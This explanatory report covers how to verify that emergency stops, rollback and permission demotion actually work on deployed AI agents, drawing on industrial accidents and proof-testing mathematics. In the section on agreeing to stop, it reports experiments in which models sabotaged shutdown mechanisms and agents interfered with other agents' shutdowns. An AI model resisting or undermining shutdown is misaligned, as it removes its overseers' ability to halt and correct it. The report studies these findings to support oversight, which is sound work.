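# Testing emergency stops, automatic rollback and automatic demotion on deployed AI systems

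## What does it mean to verify an emergency stop or an automatic demotion?

An emergency stop is a mechanism that halts a running system, such as the red button at the foot of an escalator. Either a person or an automatic signal can trigger it. Companies now want something similar for AI agents, which, unlike chatbots that only answer questions, use software tools to send emails, change customer records or pay out money. An agent's operator, or a rule the operator wrote in advance, can also remove some of the agent's permissions and leave it running. Verifying either mechanism means gathering evidence that it will work when someone needs it, on the system that is running at that moment.

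Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* divides an agent into two main parts, the AI model and the harness. The model produces text, including requests such as "refund this order". The harness is the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools and carries out its actions, so a request has no effect unless the harness acts on it.

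In this invented example, a retailer runs 500 refund agents. Together they issue two refunds a second, or 7,200 an hour, so each agent issues one about every four minutes. Each agent has one of four permission levels, which are named sets of actions it may take without further approval. At "read only", an agent can look up orders. At "draft", it can prepare a refund for a clerk to send. At "act with approval", it sends the refund itself after a clerk agrees, and at "act alone", it sends refunds without a clerk's approval. On an ordinary day, all 500 agents are at "act alone".

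Real proposals look much like this. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for running agents inside a business, has four levels. At the first, the agent drafts actions but never executes them. At the second, a human approves each action, and at the third, humans check only a sample. At the fourth, the agent acts freely and is audited later. The design assigns levels to skills, so one sales agent can assess customers freely but only draft contracts. Refunds above a set amount always need a human. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) starts lower, with an agent that may only observe. The names of the levels matter less than the actions each level permits. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) simulates six levels but gives none of them concrete permissions, leaving that choice to whoever deploys the agent.

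### The other terms

Automatic demotion reduces a system's permissions in response to evidence of trouble, while the system keeps running. Similarly, when a sensor in many cars reports an engine fault, the engine computer limits the power, but the driver can still drive slowly to a garage. The trigger for a demotion, a rollback or a stop is the signal and threshold that set it off. In a smoke alarm, the trigger is a certain density of smoke. At the retailer, it might be an hour in which more than 3% of refunds had no matching return, after which every agent drops from "act alone" to "act with approval".

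Published triggers for demotion vary. In *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, a single critical error triggers immediate demotion, as does an error rate above the threshold for two working cycles in a row. Any team member can also order a demotion without formal approval. Promotion takes at least three to eight cycles, depending on the level, because the framework is meant to guard against delegating too much too early. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for agents that repair computer networks, demotes an agent only for the category of incident in which it keeps failing.

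Automatic rollback returns a system to an earlier version when a measurement, rather than a person, triggers it. For example, a phone that fails to start after an update may reinstate its old software. The retailer's system would likewise restore the previous version of the agents if a new one doubled the complaint rate within ten minutes of release.

An interlock is a device or rule that blocks an action unless a safety condition holds. For example, a microwave oven will not run with its door open. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires the interlock on a movable guard to prevent a hazardous machine from starting until the guard is closed, and to give a stop command whenever the guard is no longer closed. The retailer's equivalent is a rule in the payment software that blocks any refund without a matching return. The agent keeps working when a refund is blocked, and may keep requesting refunds.

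The safe state is the condition in which a stopped system does no further harm, and it is not always "off". A lift that halts between floors traps its passengers, so its safe state is at a floor with the door open. A refund agent that halts after marking an order "refunded" but before sending the money leaves a customer unpaid and a record that is wrong. Demotion can also leave work unfinished. If an agent that handles two refunds a second is demoted to "act with approval", clerks must approve two refunds a second. At 30 seconds each, that takes 60 clerks at once; with ten, the queue grows by 100 refunds a minute. The definition of a level should therefore say who takes over as well as list the actions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) defines each of its levels both by what the agent does and by who or what provides the fallback when it cannot continue.

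A latent fault is a fault in a safety mechanism that stays hidden until someone tests the mechanism or needs it, such as a flat spare tyre in the boot of a car.

### Five links in a chain

An emergency stop, a rollback and a demotion all have to complete the same five steps. An interlock also goes through these steps, in a fraction of a second, each time an agent attempts the action the interlock guards.

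| Link | At the retailer | One way it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | A monitor counts refunds that have no matching return | The monitor reads yesterday's figures |
| Decide to act | The duty manager, or a written rule, orders the stop | Nobody on the night shift has the authority |
| Deliver the order | The order reaches the software that controls the agents' accounts | An outage has cut off that software |
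| Take effect everywhere | All 500 agents stop, and so do refunds waiting in a queue | 40 agents run at a second hosting company and keep paying |
| Stay in effect | Nothing restarts until a named person permits it | A program that revives crashed agents revives these |

The links work in series, so the whole mechanism is less reliable than any one of them. Suppose each of the five links works 95 times out of 100 and the failures are independent. The whole chain then works 0.95⁵ of the time, or about 77 times out of 100. This estimate may be too high or too low because failures are not always independent, and one outage can take out both the monitor and the channel for the order. Even so, testing the button alone shows little about whether the whole chain will work. A partial failure is expensive too, because the 40 agents in the table, 8% of the total, would go on making about 576 refunds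 an hour.

Sellers of stop buttons offer the least help with detecting a problem and deciding to stop. The security company CrowdStrike has launched a tool that it says terminates a misbehaving agent, blocks it from launching again and cuts off its network access. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security firm Mitiga objected that "a brake doesn’t tell you when to press it". His objection applies even to simple machines. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and was trapped when his clothing caught in the steps. Riders went past him and a marked stop button for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and nothing in the account suggests the button was faulty. The man died ten days later.

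It is harder to make a stop take effect everywhere in software than on an escalator, because an agent can pass work to other systems. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* describes an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, and somebody has to find out whether it is pending, complete or still possible to stop. Machines that work together have long posed a similar problem, and the Machinery Regulation requires that their emergency stop be able to halt all related equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous.

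The same regulation requires a stop command to hold until someone specifically overrides it. Releasing the button must only permit a restart, never cause one. A railway accident shows what can happen when a stop does not hold. In July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train loaded with crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and set too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes. According to Perez, a fire broke out in the lead locomotive, and firefighters shut the locomotive down, as railway instructions directed. With nothing supplying the air brakes, their pressure leaked away. The train rolled into the town, and forty-seven people died.

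### Why stopping gets harder as activity spreads

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, distinguishes four kinds of stop. An escalator is the simple case because anyone can see the danger, anyone may press the button, and stopping is generally safe. A chemical plant has to be shut down in sequence, because an abrupt halt can release heat and pressure that the running process keeps under control. Stopping a train also requires coordination, because it changes what the trains behind it can safely do. AI agents can combine all of these difficulties. Their activity runs across models, tools, cloud services and the companies that own them, so work halted in one place may continue in another, and the system may act to get around the halt.

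The last case is awkward because different companies can own different parts of the system. In the invented example, an AI developer might run the model, the retailer the harness, a cloud company the servers and a bank the payments. Each can stop its own part, but on Perez's analysis none of them can stop the whole. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) makes the same point about the strongest AI systems, which run across many computers and have no single off switch.

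### Agreeing to stop and being unable to continue

An operator can tell an agent to stop or make it impossible for the agent to continue. These are easy to confuse because both may end with an on-screen message confirming that the agent has stopped.

Stopping an agent by telling it to shut down depends on the model complying. Perez reviews experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues ran thirteen models through more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that take priority over a user's messages, made most models resist more. Perez notes that these scenarios were artificial and that the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16% in a separate benchmark of realistic, harmless situations.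 Agents may also interfere with each other's shutdowns. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes a September 2026 experiment by Knecht and colleagues on 17 models, in which agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% in the controls. This was also a laboratory result, so it doesn't show how often agents interfere in ordinary use.

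An agent can also be too ready to stop, and if it stops for anybody, its operator hardly controls it. In one case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

Stopping an agent from outside does not depend on what the model writes. If a model writes "refund this order", money moves only when the harness passes the request on and the payment service accepts it. An operator can stop the refund by revoking the agent's credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open its accounts) or cutting its connection, even if the model keeps producing the request. In its guidance of August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns organisations not to rely solely on safeguards inside the model or the agent framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC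 Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. It also advises them to keep an emergency shutdown that can rapidly "pull the plug", as CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports. Gulf News reports that, according to the guidance, killing the agent's own processes may not be enough, and the operator may have to restrict network access and break the link between the agents and the computers that run their models.

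A refund agent that responds to a stop order by finishing the refund in progress and then stopping reaches a safe state more cleanly than one that loses its credentials mid-payment. But the retailer cannot count on the agent to cooperate, and a test that records only the agent's reply doesn't show whether the stop works. The drill that Homeland Security Newswire recommends checks that the agent can no longer reach any systems and is no longer doing anything. The drill also has to take place while the agents are working as a team.

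### Three claims about one button

"We have an emergency stop" can mean at least three things. It may mean that the mechanism exists, which a design document or a look at the control panel can show. It may mean that the mechanism worked in a past test, and showing this requires a dated record of what the testers stopped and how they knew it had stopped. Or it may mean that the mechanism would work now on the live system, which serves real customers and handles real money. Only the third claim helps a duty manager who has to stop the system, but it is a prediction, so no record can fully establish it.

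Much of the confusion comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for the next. *The Agentic Company OS* stores the level of each skill in that skill's own file and records every change of level so that an auditor can trace it. These records are good evidence that someone ordered a demotion, but they don't show whether refunds stopped going out without approval. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill for broadband companies that goes further. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes, with one notification pending and one account update in a queue, and withdraws its permission halfway through. Someone then checks, without relying on a green light on a dashboard, whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials stopped working and any tasks handed to other agents ended. A pass would be solid support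 for the claim about a past test, but weaker evidence about the live system, because the agent and the changes were both stand-ins.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies this caution to promotions. Under its rule, expired or inapplicable evidence cannot justify giving an agent more authority, and evidence from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) counts only for that sandbox. The same reasoning applies to the mechanism that would stop the agent. Some public bodies have begun to ask for more than proof that a stop worked once. The Machinery Regulation requires emergency stops to be "available and operational at all times". Financial Express reports that California's governor signed an order in September 2026 calling for recommendations on shutoffs for the most advanced AI models, with ongoing independent checks of their effectiveness.

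Ongoing checks matter because the system that the stop controls keeps changing. Operators replace models, add tools, issue new credentials and start more agents, and any of these changes can introduce a hidden fault in a stop that nobody has touched. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for supervising agents that write software, proposes reviewing an agent's level after a model upgrade and demoting the agent automatically if its results get worse. An upgrade is also a reason to retest the stop. If the retailer's stop passed a test in June and the retailer moved 40 agents to a second hosting company in July, the test record is still accurate, but the stop misses those 40 agents.

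## Why do stops that exist on paper fail when they are used?

The retailer whose stop misses 40 agents is invented, but operators of escalators, oil rigs, rockets, trading systems and driverless cars have had similar surprises. In each of the six cases below, an organisation had a way to stop or reverse what its machine was doing. In five, a person or an automatic signal triggered it, but the machine still did not reach a safe state in time.

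### A button that nobody pressed

The simplest mechanism is the button on the escalator involved in the February 2026 death at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. According to Perez, two riders tried to help by briefly pulling at the man, then moved on. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about twelve people walked past before somebody called emergency services, roughly 18 minutes after the fall. That call brought an employee, who stopped the escalator at 5:21 a.m.

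The failure was in the decision to press the button. Any member of the public may press it, so authority was not the problem. None of these accounts gives the date of the last test, but the escalator would probably have passed a routine one, in which a technician presses the button and the steps stop. On 31 July another rider's clothing caught in an escalator at the same station. A fellow passenger hit the stop, and the woman escaped with a hand injury, as Elevator World's *MBTA Escalators Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026) reports. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) identifies the passenger as the person just ahead of her. Two incidents are too few to explain why people do or don't press the button, but it may matter that this passenger was already close to the one at the bottom.

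The transit authority could have exposed the February failure in advance only by staging an emergency in front of people who had no warning and timing their response. This is hard to do decently with the public, but much easier with staff. The retailer could show a night-shift clerk a screen full of unmatched refunds, without announcing a drill, and measure how long it takes for anyone to order the stop.

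### Faults that a full test would have hidden

A blowout preventer is a stack of valves and cutting blades that sits on top of an oil well on the seabed. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas rose from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing eleven people and injuring seventeen. The preventer should have cut the drillpipe running through it and sealed the well.

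According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), a crew member pressed the emergency disconnect button between three and seven minutes after the first explosion, and there is no sign that anything happened. The explosion probably severed the cables and the hydraulic line that linked the rig to the seabed. If so, the stop failed because the command never reached the equipment on the seabed.

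The rig had a backup for this situation, a deadman system. It fires automatically when the seabed controls have lost all of the following: power and communication from the rig, contact with each other, and hydraulic pressure. Two control pods, blue and yellow, each held two computers, and any one of the four should have been able to close the blades alone.

Both pods had hidden faults. In the blue pod, bad wiring had drained the battery. In the yellow pod, a valve with two electromagnetic coils had been miswired. Either coil could open the valve alone, but when both were on they worked against each other and it stayed shut. The Board concludes that the yellow pod probably worked only because a weak battery left one coil dead, which let the other open the valve. The blades then closed, but pressure in the well had bent the pipe off-centre, so they cut only part of it. The puncture let the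 well flow again, minutes after the crew had sealed it with another part of the stack.

The Board thinks the deadman's order most likely arrived, because two faults cancelled each other out, but then failed to take effect. This sequence contradicts several earlier theories, some of which the Board could not rule out.

Every week, the Deepwater Horizon's crew tested the parts of the blowout preventer that they needed for daily drilling. They did not test the deadman effectively, and neither US regulations nor recommended industry practice required them to. No instrument monitored its batteries either. After the accident, both the regulator and the industry's standards body called for tests. Under the industry standard, testers cut the power and hydraulics and watch whether the system completes its sequence. The Board objects that a system can pass this test with only one of its four computers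 working. The Deepwater Horizon's faulty preventer could have passed it with fresh batteries in the blue pod.

The manufacturer's factory test does better because it runs each of the four computers alone, removing power and hydraulic pressure in one order and then in the other. After the first removal, the tester waits 30 seconds to check that the system does not fire too early. The Board found that neither the miswired valve nor the wiring in the blue pod could have passed this test. Likewise, if a retailer has two ways of cutting off its agents, such as revoking their credentials and closing their network connection, a drill that uses both at once can show only that at least one of them works.

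Even a perfect wiring test would not have revealed the problem with the bent pipe. The manufacturer had designed the blades to cut a pipe in the centre of the stack, so someone had to test, or at least calculate, a cut on a pipe pushed to one side to find the weakness. The Board also found that the blades could not reliably cut the thicker pipe that the rig had used in all its drilling operations except on the day of the accident.

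Tests can have hidden faults too. In the first round of forensic work on the preventer, investigators used a test unit with a switch that they believed let them power one coil or both. The switch did the reverse of what they selected, so they misread the results until a later round. They also missed the weak battery until they measured it under a realistic load. The Board found a similar problem when it investigated the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Technicians there had tested a level alarm by pushing its float up with a metal rod, which hid a defect in the float that probably kept the alarm from sounding during the accident.

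### An order that took effect too late

Time to effect is the time from the event that triggers a stop until the unwanted activity ceases. It was too long on SpaceX's first full Starship flight, in April 2023. The rocket went off course and began to tumble, and its onboard safety system fired explosive charges to destroy it, but the rocket took longer to break up than it should have.

A test of the command link and the detonators would have passed, because both worked. The fault was in the explosion's effect on the rocket. To find it, engineers needed to fire the charges against a tank of the same build, under similar pressure, and time how long the tank took to break up.

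Software has the same gap between carrying out a stop order and ending the activity. If a system issues two refunds a second, a stop that takes five minutes to reach every queue lets 600 refunds through, even if the log shows that the order arrived immediately.

### Stops that made things worse

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare, which delivers and filters traffic for other organisations' websites, caused an outage with its own kill switch. The switch disables misbehaving firewall rules. Staff were rolling out protection against a newly disclosed software vulnerability when they found that an internal testing tool could not handle the change, so they used the kill switch to turn the tool off (Cloudflare, 2025).

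The tool relied on an unusual rule, whose action was to "execute" another set of rules. The switch skipped that rule, as intended. Later code then looked for the results of the rules that had not run, found nothing and failed, so the affected websites returned errors. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, and the outage lasted about 25 minutes. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident within three minutes. Staff reversed the change 21 minutes after declaring the incident, and service returned about a minute later.

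The kill switch's order reached the whole network within about a minute, and the rule stopped running as intended. But stopping it caused trouble because the surrounding software was not in a safe state without the rule. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), on the blog Surfing Complexity, classes the episode as harm from a system designed to improve reliability.

Unlike the deadman on the oil rig, Cloudflare's switch had worked in several earlier incidents, and staff followed the standard procedure when they used it. But they had never applied it to an "execute" rule, and doing so triggered an error that had been in the code for years. Testing the switch on each type of rule in a copy of the system would have exposed the error, but only if the copy ran the older of the two versions of the traffic-handling program that Cloudflare was using. A test on the newer version would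 have passed.

A canary release, in which a change goes to a small share of traffic first, would have limited the damage. Cloudflare released new software that way, but the kill switch relied on a configuration system that sends changes to every server within seconds. In a later post, Cloudflare called this difference a serious gap. However, a gradual rollout would delay an operator who needs to disable a dangerous rule quickly.

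Knight Capital, an American brokerage, made its losses worse by going back to an earlier version of its software. The SEC, the US stock-market regulator, described the case in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market, still contained an old function that nobody meant to use. That function had a stop, a count that ended the small orders once they had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting code to another part of the program, and the SEC found that this left the old function defective. Knight never retested the code after the move, according to Feldman's summary of the case for law students, also titled *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

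The fault stayed hidden for seven years. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked, according to SiliconANGLE (2013). On 1 August, orders meant for the new code reached the eighth server and set off the old function instead. The router sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to SEC figures reported by Advisor.ca. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

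Its engineers tried to stop the flood by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. According to the SEC's order, this made matters worse. The old function was still on those servers, and without the new code, incoming orders began to trigger it there too. The engineers removed the code by hand, but an automatic rollback to the same version would have had the same result. That version had been safe in July, when no customer was sending the new kind of order, but was no longer safe in August, when customers were sending them.

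Before the market opened that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old function, but nobody acted on them. Three simple tests could have helped. Sending one order through the old function after the 2005 move would have shown that the count no longer worked. Comparing the eight servers would have found the one that lacked the new code. The rollback also needed testing, by sending the new kind of order to a copy of the previous version.

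In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise stopped after a collision, but the stop failed because the taxi started moving again. A car with a human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the taxi's path. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and began an automatic pull-over, a manoeuvre for clearing the road after a crash, dragging her along underneath.

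Pulling over may well be safe for a taxi with a dented door, but a taxi with a person underneath has to stay where it is. The taxi therefore failed twice, first to detect what had happened and then to stay stopped. Trials in which the taxi bumps another vehicle and pulls over would have made the manoeuvre look safe. Exposing the fault required a test with a dummy on the ground, partly under the taxi and out of its sensors' view. A stop that stayed engaged, as the EU's Machinery Regulation requires for machinery, would have kept the taxi still.

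### What stopped the AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Cruise's taxi is the only AI system among these six cases, so Perez also used the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Its May 2026 edition held 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop a set of questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently answer the questions for the other 1,400. The models first excluded 187 incidents in which they judged that the AI system was not central to the harm. For the remaining 1,213, they recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible.

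Perez found no stop in 972 of the 1,213 incidents (80%). Withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez counts the incident as having no stop.

Institutions made most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew or suspended their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, was used in only 32.

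Perez examined why nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped it but did not, much as at Davis station. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not in place. In 506 of those, the technical means existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use them or to make others do so. In the remaining 126, somebody would have had to build the technology first. The proportions are very different for agentic systems, which Perez defines as those that pursue an objective over several steps and act on the world with little supervision.

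| Kind of system | Incidents | Share with a stop | Stop missing for lack of authority | Stop missing for lack of technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

Agentic systems were stopped more often than the others, even after Perez adjusted for the type of harm. Perez does not know whether this is because people are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. Agentic systems with no available stop usually lacked the technology for one, which fits the physical cases above better than the retailer's. The 30 agentic systems in the last column are 15 vehicles, eight robots, six software agents and one other system, and a company can't learn much about its refund agents from six cases.

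The coding is uncertain. The two models gave the same answer about what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and about whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Perez resolved the disagreements under a procedure written beforehand, and personally decided those that involved agentic systems or physical harm.

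Agreement between the models does not guarantee accuracy. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, mostly difficult ones, and changed the classification of five. The split between missing authority and missing technology is even less reliable, because Perez has no figure for how often the models agreed on it. The split also depends on counting deepfakes and similar content as a lack of authority. A reader who thinks no technology can reliably screen out such content would move many of those incidents to the last column.

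Public reports coded this way can give a rough picture of who halts AI systems when harm becomes news, and of how rarely a built-in switch does it, but they are much less useful for judging whether existing switches work. A stop that prevents harm seldom reaches the news, so the 80% partly reflects how incidents get into the database. Perez's feasibility scale also has only four categories: a stop was available and used, available and unused, possible but absent, or impossible. It has no separate category for a stop that somebody tried and that failed, as happened on the oil rig.

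### What the six cases have in common

In the rocket, Cloudflare, Knight and taxi cases, the machine carried out the order it received. The charges fired, the rule stopped running, the new code came off the servers and the taxi pulled over. A log of completed orders would have recorded a success each time. The failure was visible only in what the stop was supposed to protect, such as the websites that no longer loaded or the pedestrian under the taxi, so a useful test has to measure the result there.

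The conditions also differed from those the mechanism had worked in before or was designed for. Cloudflare's switch was applied to a new type of rule, Knight's old software received a new type of order, and the preventer's blades closed on a bent pipe. Running the usual tests more often would not have revealed any of these faults, because those tests did not include these conditions. Somerville fits this pattern least well. The button there very likely worked throughout, but nobody had tested whether strangers would use it.

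These cases were included because the stops failed, so they don't show how often stops fail. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of times stops were used as well as the number of times they failed, and successful uses are much less well documented. The button press at Davis station in July got a few sentences in the local news. Cloudflare had used its kill switch successfully "on a number of occasions" before December 2025, but it has not said how many.

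## How do hazardous industries test their stops, and what does a passed test prove?

Chemical plants, oil platforms and nuclear power stations may go years without an emergency, so there is almost no record of how their shutdown systems perform in real use. Operators estimate a system's reliability by triggering it on purpose. A proof test is a periodic check for hidden faults in a safety mechanism, so that engineers can repair them before an emergency.

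Two international standards set out how to test these stops. IEC 61508 covers safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts in any industry, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries. Both cover the whole loop, for instance a sensor that measures the level in a tank, a controller that compares the level with a limit, and a valve that shuts off the inflow. Both express reliability as the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safety mechanism does not work when it is needed.

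The standards sort mechanisms that plants rarely need into four bands, called safety integrity levels. *Proof Testing* (Green, 2016) gives the average failure rate for level 1 as between 1% and 10% of the times the mechanism is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so a level 4 mechanism fails fewer than one time in 10,000.

### From a fault rate to a chance of failure

Some faults show immediately, such as a broken wire, which may trigger a shutdown by mistake. This interrupts production but leaves the plant safe. A valve that has rusted open goes unnoticed until someone tries to close it. According to *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*, guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the chance that such a hidden fault has occurred grows with time, and so does the probability of failure on demand, until someone finds the fault and repairs it.

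Suppose latent faults occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. A test every T hours finds every fault, and engineers repair it at once. Right after a test, the chance of a fault is zero. After t hours it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt as long as λt is small. The chance therefore climbs in an almost straight line from zero to λT, then drops back to zero at the next test. An emergency can come at any point along that line, so the average is half the peak:

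average probability of failure on demand ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

A valve that develops two latent faults per million hours has about one every 57 years. With yearly tests, the test interval T is 8,760 hours, and the valve's average chance of failing on demand is 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0088, or about one failure in 114 demands. This just qualifies for safety integrity level 2. On the day before a test, the chance is twice the average, about 1.8%. Testing every six months would halve both figures.

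Past tests are one of the best sources for estimating the rate λ. If a company tests 100 similar valves once a year and finds two of them stuck, it can estimate the rate at two faults in 876,000 hours, or 2.3 per million hours. A guideline from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, describes how oil and gas operators can recalculate failure rates while an installation is running and change the test intervals to match. This only works if operators record the result of each test, not just that it was done.

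### Testing part of a stop

A full test of a shutdown valve closes it completely, which interrupts the flow and may halt the plant. Many plants therefore run partial-stroke tests between full tests. The controller closes the valve by perhaps a tenth or a fifth of its travel, then reopens it while production continues. If the valve moves, it is not stuck, and the device that drives it has power. But the test can't show that the valve will close fully or seal once closed.

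Nuclear reactors have a similar test for control rods, which absorb neutrons. Inserting all the rods into the core would shut the reactor down, so operators test each one by moving it a little. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) circulated model requirements for this test with Marcus (1993), in *Associated Documents for Proposed Generic Letter on Reduced Testing Requirements*. Under these requirements, operators of pressurised-water reactors move each rod at least ten steps in one direction, and operators of boiling-water reactors move each withdrawn rod at least one notch.

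To see what partial tests are worth, suppose a monthly partial test finds 70% of the faults in the valve above, and the yearly full test finds the rest. The 70% can stay hidden for a month at most (730 hours), and the other 30% for up to a year:

0.7 × λ × 730/2 + 0.3 × λ × 8,760/2 = 0.0005 + 0.0026 = 0.0031

The partial test cuts the chance of failure by almost two-thirds, from 0.0088 to 0.0031. Running it weekly instead of monthly would lower that chance only to 0.0027, because most of the remaining risk comes from faults that the partial test can't find.

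Full proof tests also miss faults, though Stewart (2017) notes in Valve Magazine that many people assume they are 100% effective. If the yearly test finds only 90% of a valve's faults, and the other 10% stay hidden until the company replaces the valve after ten years, the valve's average probability of failing on demand rises to 0.0166. The missed 10% adds as much to that average as a whole year of undetected faults, and the valve drops from safety integrity level 2 to level 1. Stewart adds that a less thorough proof test may be acceptable if automatic diagnostics already find many of the faults.

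The retailer could run a partial test by revoking one refund agent's credentials every day and checking that the agent can no longer send money. This would show that the revocation service works, but not whether it can cut off all 500 agents at once or whether it covers the 40 at the second hosting company.

Testing destroys some safety parts. Boiling-water reactors have a backup system that pumps a neutron-absorbing solution into the reactor if the control rods fail. The system opens its valves with explosive charges, which can fire only once. The NRC's model requirements therefore have operators fire a charge in one of the system's loops at each refuelling and install a replacement from a batch in which another charge has already fired successfully. The evidence that the new charge will work comes entirely from other charges in its batch, so it depends on the manufacturer making every charge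 in a batch alike.

### When testing does harm

A test can also take the protection away for a while. An engineer who is testing a shutdown valve may have to bypass it, and an emergency during that hour would find it out of service. If each test disables the protection for τ hours, the protection is out of service for a fraction τ/T of the time, and its total unavailability becomes

λT/2 + τ/T

Lengthening the test interval T increases λT/2 and decreases τ/T. Their total is lowest where its derivative, λ/2 − τ/T², is zero, which is at T = √(2τ/λ). For the valve above and a one-hour test, this interval is √(2/0.000002) = 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

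| Time between tests | Latent faults (λT/2) | Testing (τ/T) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week (168 hours) | 0.0002 | 0.0060 | 0.0061 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 |
| 1 year (8,760 hours) | 0.0088 | 0.0001 | 0.0089 |

Testing weekly is three times worse than testing every six weeks, although it finds faults much sooner. The interval does not have to be exact, since testing every 500 or every 2,000 hours gives a total of 0.0025, only a quarter above the minimum. The length of each test matters a good deal. If a test disabled the valve for one minute instead of an hour, the best interval would be about five days. Software stops may have this advantage, because an automated check can be very short.

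Tests can do harm in other ways besides removing the protection for an hour. In the United States, the NRC sets which tests nuclear plants must run and how often, and by the 1980s the volume of testing had become a safety concern in itself. *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks* (Kim, Martorell and colleagues, 1992) reports that people often described the requirements as "too much too often". The study, done at Brookhaven National Laboratory for the NRC, compared the risk from the faults that a test could find with the risk that the test itself created.

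*Including Test Errors in Evaluating Surveillance Test Intervals*, a shorter paper by Kim, Martorell and colleagues on the same work, separates four sources of risk caused by tests. A test can cause a sudden reactor shutdown, wear out the equipment, or take it out of service while the test lasts. The crew can also make a mistake when restoring the equipment, such as leaving a valve in the wrong position.

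The clearest example from Kim and colleagues is a test of the valves that close off the steam pipes leaving a boiling-water reactor. If a valve closes by mistake during the test, the reactor may have to shut down suddenly. A sudden shutdown is usually harmless, but each one relies on other safety systems, which may fail. Kim and colleagues took the frequency of such mistakes from incident reports for 30 reactors in 1985 and used it in a risk model of one plant.

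With a test every three months, latent faults in the valves contributed about 0.52 core-damage accidents per million years of operation, and test-caused shutdowns contributed about 0.18. The risk from latent faults is proportional to the interval between tests, while the risk from shutdowns is inversely proportional to it. Their sum is lowest at 54 days, when the two risks are equal. Kim and colleagues mention a plant that was testing its valves every two weeks. On their figures, the total at that interval would be about 1.25 per million years, compared with 0.70 for quarterly tests.

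Kim and colleagues also suggest that plants could lengthen the interval to 150 days, which would raise the total to 0.96. They call this 38% increase marginal, presumably because the risk is tiny either way. They advise against making an interval more than about twice as long, because operators who rarely perform a test may make more mistakes when they do.

Nuclear plants keep diesel generators to power their safety equipment if the grid fails, and each test start wears them a little. In a model by Kim and colleagues, monthly tests removed more risk than they added for about five years after an overhaul, and quarterly tests did so for about 28 years. But at the point where tests stopped removing more risk than they added, the total risk under quarterly testing was about three times that under monthly testing. The team warned that these numbers were rough because the wear estimates came from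 several different generators.

### What the nuclear studies changed

The NRC relied mostly on engineering judgement, along with calculations, to revise its testing requirements. Its 1993 draft relaxed testing in 27 areas for pressurised-water reactors and 15 for boiling-water reactors. Seven kinds of test went from monthly to quarterly, and turbine valve tests went from weekly to quarterly if the turbine's manufacturer agreed. Plants could leave the riskiest tests of certain safety relays until the reactor was already shut down for refuelling.

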